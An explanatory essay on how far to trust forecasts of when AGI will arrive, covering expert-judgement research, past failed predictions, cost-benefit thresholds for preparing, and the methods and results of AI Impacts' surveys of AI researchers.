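A forecaster who has no past cases can reason from a theory instead. Astronomers, for example, estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact, which nobody has observed, by extending the known relation between the size of impacts and how often they happen. Narayanan and Kapoor give several forecasts of when AGI will arrive as an example of relying on a weak theory. These forecasts assume that an AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, and then make further assumptions about how much computation a brain does.

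Critics argue that only personal judgment is left as a basis for these forecasts, and they call it "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Few changed their minds. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

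AGI dates show a similar spread. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about timelines. They add that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to check how well calibrated the forecasters are. Language models drafted most of the report's text under human direction.

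The extinction argument only partly applies to AGI, because some of it concerns tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives an event less than a 1% chance. They calculate that it could take about a hundred million scored forecasts to show that she is worse than a perfect rival. That matters when the dispute is between 1% and one in a million, but not when it is between a 20% and a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. They also say that AI milestones are more predictable than extinction, and that someone who has predicted several of them well deserves some trust when predicting the next.

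Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to AGI dates is that nobody has defined AGI well enough. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. They agreed with the number, but the question measured parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought success at exams was weak evidence of whether AI could do anyone's job.

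In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which the Manhattan Project could not have built without noticing. They expect AGI to have no threshold that everyone can see and no immediate effect on the world. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a definition based on AI's economic effects depends more on the world than on the AI system, so people can apply it only in retrospect. People can apply a definition based on tests immediately, but companies will build systems that pass the tests without being very useful.

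Forecasters must therefore choose between a precise milestone that may not matter and an important one that nobody can date. Kokotajlo and Lifland try to avoid this choice with their automated coder milestone, since a company that would rather lose its programmers than its AI has plainly passed some important point. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could be wrong about whether AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, and they want early warning systems for it, but they deny that "AGI" is a useful name for that event.

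### When expert judgment is reliable

Psychologists have studied when to trust an expert whose reasoning outsiders cannot check. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses who made excellent decisions in seconds without quite knowing how. The two spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed.

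Kahneman and Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander meets both conditions, since fires follow physical patterns and he finds out within minutes whether he judged one correctly. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not meet both. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that many professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others without knowing which are which.

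Building neural networks meets both conditions well. A researcher who changes a network's design can train a small version, see within hours or days whether its errors have fallen, and try again. After thousands of attempts, her sense of what will work deserves a lot of weight. When Hinton says a training method is promising, he is drawing on this kind of practice.

Predicting how well the best system will do on a particular test next year is harder. The feedback takes a year, and the result depends on how much companies spend as well as on the science. A forecaster can still make dozens of such predictions and learn from the errors, and enough have come due since 2022 for people to score them.

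Forecasters get no practice at predicting the date of AGI, because it will arrive only once and, until it does, a forecaster who said 2035 and another who said 2070 look equally good. Hinton held his long timeline for decades without seeing any result that could have shown whether it was right. If Narayanan and Kapoor are correct that AGI will be recognisable only in retrospect, even its arrival will give poor feedback. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, then, Hinton's intuition deserves trust about networks but not about dates.

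But their conditions apply to intuition, and some forecasts rest on explicit reasoning. An astronomer who has never seen an eclipse can still predict one because the theory behind her calculation is good. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish a model with its assumptions, so critics can challenge those assumptions regardless of how much practice the two have had. Hinton's range rests on his surprise at recent progress, which is much closer to intuition, so the conditions count more heavily against it.

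The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied expert forecasts made without these conditions. Starting in the mid-1980s, he recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and over nearly two decades he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from them. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as whether a country's military spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

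On average, the experts were barely more accurate than someone who gave all three outcomes the same chance. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-read people from other fields, and simple formulas that extended recent trends beat both groups. Experts who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. The experts most sought after by the media were also more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues, which is a problem for arguments that rely on experts' fame.

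Politics may be harder to predict than technology, since a coup can overturn a forecast in a day, while the computing power that companies use to train AI has grown fairly steadily for years. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and scaling laws are useful for prediction. Tetlock's results also pose a problem for some sceptics, because the formulas that beat his experts worked by extending trends. Someone who accepts that finding should give less weight to eminent scientists' feelings about AGI, whichever way they lean, and more to measurements of how quickly AI is improving.

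### The record since the 1950s

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted with his colleague Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years later than they predicted. In 1965 Simon wrote that by 1985 machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, which is close to a modern definition of AGI.

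Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, predicted in 1970 that machines would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke ...", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Life magazine, which interviewed him that year, reported that such machines were three to eight years away. Minsky later said that Life had misquoted him, but he had written in a 1967 book that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

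Forecasts by two people, even eminent ones, are not enough to establish a track record. In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a wider pattern in a collection of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI, the earliest from 1950. More than a third of the dated predictions put it 15 to 25 years after they were made. That gap stayed much the same over the decades, so the predicted date kept moving later.

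If experts say "about 20 years" in every decade, whether or not AGI is near, their forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a listener's mind at all. Armstrong and Sotala suggested that 15 to 25 years is a convenient distance for a forecaster because it is close enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check soon. Today's shortest timelines don't fit this pattern, since forecasts such as Kokotajlo's of an intelligence explosion in 2027 can be checked very soon.

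Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and critics still repeat this finding. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, pointed out that the published data did not sort people into experts and non-experts. She traced the result to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering at 15 to 25 years is a separate finding that doesn't depend on who counts as an expert.

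Hinton's best-known miss came in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) remembers him as saying that radiologists would be practically extinct in five years, and replies that their employment has grown. He says that radiologists use AI enthusiastically and that cheaper scans have increased demand for their work.

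Narayanan's version is harsher than what Hinton said, which was mainly that AI would read images better than doctors. Even so, a hospital that had followed Hinton's advice would now be short of doctors. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had been thinking only of image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Tetlock's experts often defended failed forecasts the same way, by saying that only the timing was off. Hinton may be right about the direction, but that doesn't help here, because the argument from outside experts relies on him for the timing.

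The radiology forecast also shows that a job can involve much more than one task. Radiologists read scans, but they also choose which scans to do, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the result. A forecaster who sees a machine master the part of a job she knows best will tend to predict too early a date for automating the whole job. The same error can affect AGI forecasts, which concern nearly all jobs.

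### What follows from past failure

Experts' past forecasts of dates have been unreliable, but that doesn't establish that AGI is far off. If nothing experts have said about timing was ever informative, their short timelines have a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader who began with a 20% chance of AGI within ten years then stays at 20% after hearing from them and has no reason to drop to 5%.

Past failures give everyone a reason to be less certain. Suppose a reader puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 20%, while an enthusiast says 90% and a sceptic says 2%. Remembering Simon and Minsky, she gives each forecaster only a 50% chance of knowing anything useful, and otherwise falls back on her own estimate. Averaging each forecast with her own gives her 55% if she considers only the enthusiast and 11% if she considers only the sceptic. The same distrust therefore lowers the enthusiast's forecast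 by 35 percentage points and raises the sceptic's by nine.

A critic might answer that the errors were not random, since Simon, Minsky and Hinton (on radiology) all predicted things too early. Perhaps readers should therefore add some years to any new forecast. This argument has some merit, especially for enthusiasts talking about their own field. But the sample is skewed, because only forecasts of early dates could have been proved wrong by now. A 1970 forecast that AGI would take until 2100 can't be shown to be too late unless AGI arrives before then.

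Experts have also expected some narrower advances to take longer than they did. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer might beat the top players in ten years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, less than two years later. Hinton now thinks his old estimate of 30 to 50 years for AGI was much too long. If he is right, he was too early about radiologists and too late about AGI during the same period. That supports a wide range of dates, and it means there is no simple way to correct his forecasts.

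The critics' own expectations need the same scrutiny. Narayanan says workplaces will take decades to reorganise around AI, and his main precedent is the electric factory, which took about 40 years to replace the steam-powered one. He and Kapoor themselves say that choosing a reference class comes down to intuition. One reader of their essay on extinction objected similarly that uncertainty also weakens their confident claim that restricting AI would probably make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that their reference class contains several well-documented technologies, while there are no past cases of AGI to count.

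Expert guesses may be weak evidence but still the best available. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts that this may be true for catastrophic risks, although he recommends ways of expressing uncertainty that don't require a probability. Someone who discards AI researchers' guesses still has to plan for some date, and will usually end up relying on their own guess.

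### Forecasts made with working systems in hand

Defenders of short timelines often reply that Simon and Minsky are the wrong comparison, because they were guessing about a technology that barely existed, when computers were far less powerful than a modern phone. Today's forecasters can watch a single system write software, answer medical questions and solve hard mathematical problems, and can measure how fast it is improving. Foolish predictions made about aircraft in 1900 were a poor reason to ignore an engineer in 1935 who expected regular flights across the Atlantic.

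Some evidence supports this reply. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that 352 experts surveyed in 2016 seemed to have predicted particular AI achievements well, though a second survey cast doubt on the result. The reply is also consistent with Kahneman and Klein, since experts in a field with working systems and regular measurements have more to learn from than Minsky had.

Critics can answer that Simon had working systems too. By 1956 he, Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw had built the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. To Simon this must have looked like the start of rapid progress, but the program worked because logic has clear rules, which most human work lacks. Hinton's 2016 forecast also failed, though he had even better grounds for it, since neural networks had recently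 overtaken every rival method at recognising images and reading scans is largely image recognition.

Narayanan thinks today's forecasters are making the same kind of mistake. His team at Princeton compared models released over about two years by three leading companies. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. A model that scores 70% might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, and a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on every task, which would make it nearly useless for unsupervised work. The usual tests give both models the same score. He also argues that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, as in much of programming, and that creative work can't be checked this way.

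Forecasters' shifting views also give critics some support. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, short timelines became popular in late 2024 and early 2025, gave way to scepticism later in 2025, and returned in early 2026, when many experts began to say that an intelligence explosion was imminent. Over the same years, it says, AI became a bit more useful every month. New evidence explains some of these swings, but experts who understood the question well would probably have changed their minds less often.

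The critics' answer is strongest against forecasts of what AI will do to work and the economy, where progress depends on hospitals, courts and employers as well as laboratories. It is weaker against forecasts like Kokotajlo's of an automated coder, which concerns one kind of work, at companies eager to automate it, on tasks that a computer can often check. Narayanan accepts part of this. In his 2026 talk he said that his framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern, and that he takes the possibility seriously, but he denied that self-improvement would automatically lead to AGI. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AGI to follow soon after self-improvement. They disagree with Narayanan about whether progress on work that a computer can check will carry over to work that it can't, and neither side has any practice predicting that.

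## Preparing without settling whose forecast is right

Kevin Roose expected AGI in about 2026, but he wrote that even if it comes in 2036, "I believe we should start preparing for it now", according to *Kevin Roose*, an entry on AGI Record, a site that logs dated predictions of AGI. Of the meanings people give to taking the forecasts seriously, this one depends least on their accuracy, because the advice would still hold if they were all ten years too early.

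Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, argues that even the sceptics' dates are now early enough to justify preparing. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when it briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and she works on AI policy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Before ChatGPT, she writes, people with short timelines said that advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and that safety research and international agreements could take that long. People with long timelines replied that there was no sign of such systems arriving in the next 30 years, so the effort would be wasted. Today someone who expects human-level AI in 15 years counts as a sceptic, even though that falls within the 10 to 20 years once given as a reason to start preparing.

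Toner recalls a 2016 post whose author wrote 8,500 words defending a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Nine years later, Roose gave 2036 as the late date.

One reader of *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that timelines had shortened mainly in tech circles. Someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon do their jobs, and they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader acknowledged that physicists may not know the newest models, but added that people in tech may not know how hard physics is. Toner's argument therefore still depends on a loose forecast, because someone who agrees with the physicists has no reason yet to prepare.

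Benjamin Todd reviewed five groups of forecasters in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* and concluded that they "neither rule in nor rule out" AGI arriving soon. He thinks their disagreement is a reason to act. If 30% of experts said your aeroplane was going to explode and 70% said it wasn't, the lack of consensus wouldn't persuade you to board.

The comparison to boarding a plane that might explode makes the choice look easier than it is. Most people would refuse to board at even a 1% chance of an explosion, because they would lose only a day by missing the flight and could die by taking it. A government that restricts AI gives up much more than a day. Also, if 30% of experts predict an explosion, that doesn't mean the chance of one is 30%.

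In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor shouldn't act as if it can't erupt just because experts find it credible that it will stay quiet. Ord adds that waiting for certainty about AI would fail, because the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is upon us and only crude responses remain. His median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to 100.

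### When preparing pays

Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing for AGI costs 1 unit. If AGI arrives within ten years, being unprepared costs 20 units, and preparation prevents half of that loss. If *p* is the probability of AGI within ten years, an unprepared society expects to lose 20*p*, while a prepared one expects to lose 1 + 10*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 10%, and above that preparing pays. In general:

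threshold = cost of preparing ÷ (loss if unprepared × share of the loss prevented)

At a probability of 15%, the expected loss is 3 units without preparation and 2.5 with it. At 50%, it is 10 units without preparation and 6 with it. Two people who hold these different forecasts should therefore both prepare, without first settling their argument. That can change if preparation costs more or prevents less.

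| Cost of preparing | Share of loss prevented | Threshold | Someone at 15% | Someone at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half | 10% | Prepares | Prepares |
| 1 | A quarter | 20% | Doesn't | Prepares |
| 1 | A tenth | 50% | Doesn't | Breaks even |
| 3 | Half | 30% | Doesn't | Prepares |
| 3 | A quarter | 60% | Doesn't | Doesn't |

A real government chooses among many measures, each with its own threshold. People whose forecasts are 15% and 50% will agree on the cheap, effective measures and disagree about some of the more expensive ones. They may also prioritise differently. The original measure gains 0.5 units at 15% and 4 units at 50%. If spending the same money on flood defences would gain 1 unit, the person at 15% should fund the flood defences first, and the person at 50% should fund the AGI measure first.

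The share of the loss that preparation prevents also depends on when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues warn that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. Suppose half the probability of AGI within ten years falls in the first three, and preparation does nothing if AGI comes that early. Preparation then prevents only a quarter of the loss on average, and the threshold doubles to 20%. So a very early forecast can weaken the case for slow preparations, such as training specialists, while strengthening the case for quick ones.

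Ord applies this reasoning to writing books. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes sooner, so he cuts the book's expected value by a fifth. Because this discount is small, he thinks people who work on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* argues instead that most people in the field should concentrate on short timelines, because an early arrival is more dangerous and would happen in a world like today's, which is easier to plan for.

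### What preparation can cost

In the example so far, a false alarm does no harm. In 1976, after a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, American officials feared a pandemic like the one in 1918 and vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The pandemic never came, the vaccine appeared to cause some cases of a rare paralysing illness, and the government stopped the programme that December. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), faulted officials for deciding more at the start than they had to. Officials could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the disease spread.

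Suppose a society that prepares for AGI loses a further 2 units of trust and attention if AGI doesn't arrive within the ten years. Its expected loss is then 1 + 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and the threshold for preparing rises from 10% to 25%, so someone who puts the probability of AGI at 15% should no longer prepare.

Ord expects a penalty of this kind in 2027, when many people who took *AI 2027* for a firm prediction may dismiss anyone who mentioned it. Officials can reduce the penalty by announcing a probability instead of a date. A minister who says there is a 15% chance of AGI within ten years has said it probably won't arrive by then, and has nothing to retract if it doesn't. This helps only partly because, as Ord says, most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining.

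Some preparations are expensive or hard to undo. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers and discourage research. Governments easily underestimate the loss of research because nobody can count the inventions researchers never pursued.

One reply is to begin with reversible steps and decide in advance what evidence would justify more. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. By its own measure, Anthropic was about halfway to the second trigger in August 2026. Sarma and colleagues also caution against relying on automatic triggers. AI has already passed thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years ago, and none changed policy dramatically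 on its own.

They also worry, more generally, that comparing the cost of preparing with a possible catastrophe can "justify almost any level of precautionary spending". Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. You almost certainly don't believe him, but he can always name a reward big enough to outweigh your doubt, so by a simple expected-value calculation you should hand over the wallet.

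This worry has much less force at 10% than at one in a million. At 10%, a measure that costs 1 unit and prevents half the loss is worth taking if the loss exceeds 20 units. At one in a million, the loss must exceed 2 million units, and there is little evidence to check an advocate's claim that it does. Errors in the probability also matter less at 10%, because a forecaster's record can hardly reveal a mistake about a one-in-a-million chance. When the probability is that small, the measure might be as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it.

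The 10% in the example is the chance of AGI, which might turn out well. If AGI led to disaster one time in ten, the chance of disaster within the decade would be 1%, and the disaster would have to cause a loss of 200 units for the average loss from AGI arriving to be 20. Justifying preparation by a one-in-a-million chance that AGI leads to human extinction brings back the original problem.

### Measures that do and don't depend on the date

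Independent testing of what AI systems can do is useful on nearly any timeline. A hospital buying software to read scans needs to know how often it fails, even if AGI is 50 years away. If AGI might arrive in 2028, a government needs people with the same skills to find out whether a new model can help design a pathogen. Incident reporting is similarly useful. Companies that deploy AI can learn from its everyday failures while the stakes are fairly low, as airlines learn from near misses.

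Basic security is also worth having whichever forecast is right, because any company with valuable software should protect it from criminals. Keeping out the best foreign intelligence services costs far more and slows researchers down, so it is worthwhile mainly if the models will soon be valuable enough for a determined state to try to steal them.

Other measures depend more on when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues give the example of aggressive near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if timelines are short. They point out that waiting to see what happens to jobs also relies on a forecast, because it assumes that disruption will take years. They would let spending respond to job losses as they appear, but start building capacity for unemployment insurance and retraining now, since the legislation and administration take years.

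How much harmless progress an indefinite pause on developing frontier models would give up depends on when dangerous systems would otherwise arrive. If they were two years away, it would give up little, but if they were 30 years away, it could give up decades of better medicine and software. Campaigners nevertheless sometimes claim that the case for such drastic measures doesn't depend on the date either. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US argues that most updates to timelines don't matter to someone with a strong intervention, in this case an indefinite pause.

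Ord favours a narrower restriction. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, but finds it credible enough to want a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable deal between the United States and China. If superintelligence is distant, the moratorium would for years forbid little that anyone could build, though someone would still have to pay for the monitoring.

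### Resilience and precaution

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject short timelines but still recommend preparing. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". Resilience here means being able to absorb harm and recover from it, with defences spread across society. For instance, if criminals use AI to find flaws in software, the companies that write it can use AI to find and fix those flaws first.

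Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the four kinds of measure that Narayanan and Kapoor propose. Some protect democratic institutions, some build the technical and policy skills that later defences will need, and some help however AI develops. Only the fourth kind assumes that AI stays under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change, yet they propose many of the same measures as people who fear fast change. This agreement supports those measures better than another short timeline would, because Narayanan and Kapoor's advice doesn't depend on short timelines.

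*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, opposes nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. The essay warns that governments that fail to invest in resilience now may later have to take extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. The education writer Stephen Downes highlights the main objection the essay considers, which is that resilience needs action and money from many more people and organisations than nonproliferation does.

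*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, and forecasts a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years. If that is right, hospitals and power companies may not have time to adapt.

Toner suggests a way to time preparations without a forecast. She uses the term **adaptation buffer**. As the host explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, this is the period between the first demonstration of a capability, usually at great expense, and the point when it becomes cheap and widely available. Society can use that period to build defences against the specific capability. Toner doesn't describe herself as having short timelines, but she thinks advanced AI is likely enough to warrant "quite a lot of preparation". A buffer gives society time to prepare for misuse by people who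 get the technology later, but no time if the first such system is already dangerous in its developer's hands.

Yoshua Bengio is most concerned about that last danger. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that when an action might cause severe and irreversible harm, people should hold back even before the danger is proven. They propose building AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In October 2025 Bengio and Hinton also signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

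Bengio disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether society will be able to recover from its first serious AI failure. Resilience suits harms that people can survive and learn from, such as fraud or most cyberattacks. If the first serious failure could be permanent, restricting development in advance makes more sense than relying on recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic interventions to prevent a loss of control could backfire. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic summarizes their case as being that such interventions would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal technology.

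Suppose a drastic measure has the same cost and benefit as the original example, but also does 5 units of harm if AGI doesn't arrive within ten years. Its threshold is 40%, so someone who puts the chance of AGI by then at 15% should reject it, and someone who puts it at 50% should accept it. Bengio could answer that 20 units is far too low for a loss that nobody can undo. If the loss is 200 units, the threshold falls to about 6%, and both should accept the measure. So for drastic measures, people still have to argue about both the forecast and the size of the loss.

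## What surveys of experts outside the companies find

Kevin Roose's argument depends on outside experts in general expecting AGI soon, but its best-known evidence is the views of a few people who became famous partly for predicting it. Listing more people like them wouldn't show whether Hinton, Bengio, Kokotajlo and Lifland are typical of outside experts.

A journalist who looks for such people will find some whether or not AGI is near, just as she could always find ten converts to short timelines. Her list is therefore almost no evidence. A random sample would be much stronger evidence. In the invented example used earlier, each outside expert has an 80% chance of saying "soon" if AGI is near and a 40% chance if it isn't.

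If a reader picks ten experts at random and eight say AGI will come soon, that is strong evidence that it will. Provided the ten formed their views independently, this result has roughly a 30% chance if AGI is near and a 1% chance if it isn't, which makes it about 28 times as likely if AGI is near. If only three of the ten had said "soon", the result would have been even stronger evidence against AGI being near. The useful figure is therefore the share of experts who hold a view, and estimating it requires surveying a large group chosen without regard to their opinions.

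### Researchers who publish at the main conferences

Since 2016, AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The main milestone in these surveys is **high-level machine intelligence** (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is harder to reach than AGI as most people define it, because "every task" includes physical work.

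For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts wrote to 18,459 working addresses and heard from 2,778 researchers, or 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reported the results and later appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that nothing disrupts scientific progress.

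The group collected responses to its next survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The details come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in 2023 at any of five major conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. Their combined date for HLMI was 2042.

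| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

None of these is a short timeline. A forecast made in December 2024 would need a median of about 2034 or earlier to count as short, and the researchers' date was eight years after that. That date is near the end of Bengio's range, which runs to 2043, and well inside Hinton's.

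The researchers have nevertheless shortened their timelines, as the famous converts did. In 2016 they thought HLMI was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 they thought it was 18. The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. In the older predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied, by contrast, AI stayed about 20 years off for decades.

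### How AI Impacts turns the answers into one date

AI Impacts derives the 2047 date from curves fitted to researchers' answers, so it is not simply the year that a typical researcher would name. Each respondent gives three points, for example the years by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. An analyst then fits a smooth probability distribution to each person's points and combines the distributions into one (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*), and both steps need judgement.

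AI Impacts combines individual researchers' forecasts by averaging them. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 30%. The average is 50%, so the combined median is 2040, even though two of the three think HLMI probably won't have arrived by then. A minority who expect HLMI very early can also raise the average probability for the early years. That may be why the combined forecast in the 2023 survey was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, while Bengio's range from the same year implied only about a 5% chance of AGI before 2028.

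Respondents also disagreed far more than the single date suggests. When analysts pooled the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents' own medians ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120. So only about a quarter had a median before 2045, and the share with a short timeline, which in 2023 meant a median by 2033, must have been smaller. This is the survey's best evidence on whether Hinton and Bengio are typical, and it suggests that researchers with clearly short timelines were a minority in 2023.

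### Who didn't answer

Most of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted never replied. If those who did reply had unusual views, the results could be badly wrong. For example, if 300 of 1,000 researchers have short timelines, and 16% of those 300 reply but only 8% of the other 700 do, the survey would get 48 replies from the first group and 56 from the second. Researchers with short timelines would then make up 46% of the replies but only 30% of the researchers contacted.

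AI Impacts checked for this problem by comparing response rates across groups of researchers. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits like career stage, which AI Impacts could look up for people who ignored the invitation. It is less reassuring about opinions, because the opinions of people who didn't respond are unknown.

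A commenter on a forum copy of one of AI Impacts' posts argued that even a twofold effect of this kind would be surprising, because the invitation described a survey about "progress in AI", which gives people with one view of the future no obvious reason to answer twice as often as others. He was discussing views on AI risk, but his reason applies to timelines too. Someone who finds human-level AI a silly subject might still delete the email, or might answer because the subject annoys them, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

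Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its addresses. This is a defect in a study of the whole field, but partly an advantage for a reader who wants to hear from people outside the companies, although the sample still includes some company researchers. It also means that the sample is missing some of the optimists who, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, leave universities to work on a technology they believe in.

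### One future, two dates

AI Impacts also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years.

The two answers are inconsistent. Jobs consist largely of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every job. Full automation in this sense should come at about the same time as HLMI, or even before it. Job-protection laws or a preference for human nurses can't explain a delay of half a century, because the question is about feasibility, not adoption.

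Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and wording probably account for some of it. The occupations version asks respondents about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before asking about all jobs. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon dealing with an unexpected bleed may give a later date than someone asked about "tasks" in the abstract. If so, the HLMI question makes the problem seem too easy, or the occupations question makes it seem too hard, and the survey can't show which.

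Sarma and colleagues list such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that the first rounds showed how sensitive the answers were to framing, so the group has kept all the versions of its questions and asked them almost unchanged in each round.

Someone who quotes only 2042, or a sceptic who quotes only 2098, leaves out half of the result. The change over time is more trustworthy than either date, because the wording stayed the same and so can't explain why both dates became earlier in 2023 and again in 2024.

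The same surveys provide some evidence about intelligence explosions, which Kokotajlo's forecast relies on. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers whether the argument for one was broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% of respondents thought the argument was probably correct, 21% thought the chances were about even and 50% thought it was unlikely to be correct. So the idea already had a substantial following among researchers years before Hinton described many of them as newly persuaded that an explosion could come soon.

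### Doubting a method is different from giving a late date

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main academic societies. The survey appeared in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research, written by a panel that the association's president set up. It had 475 respondents, most of them academics, and 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

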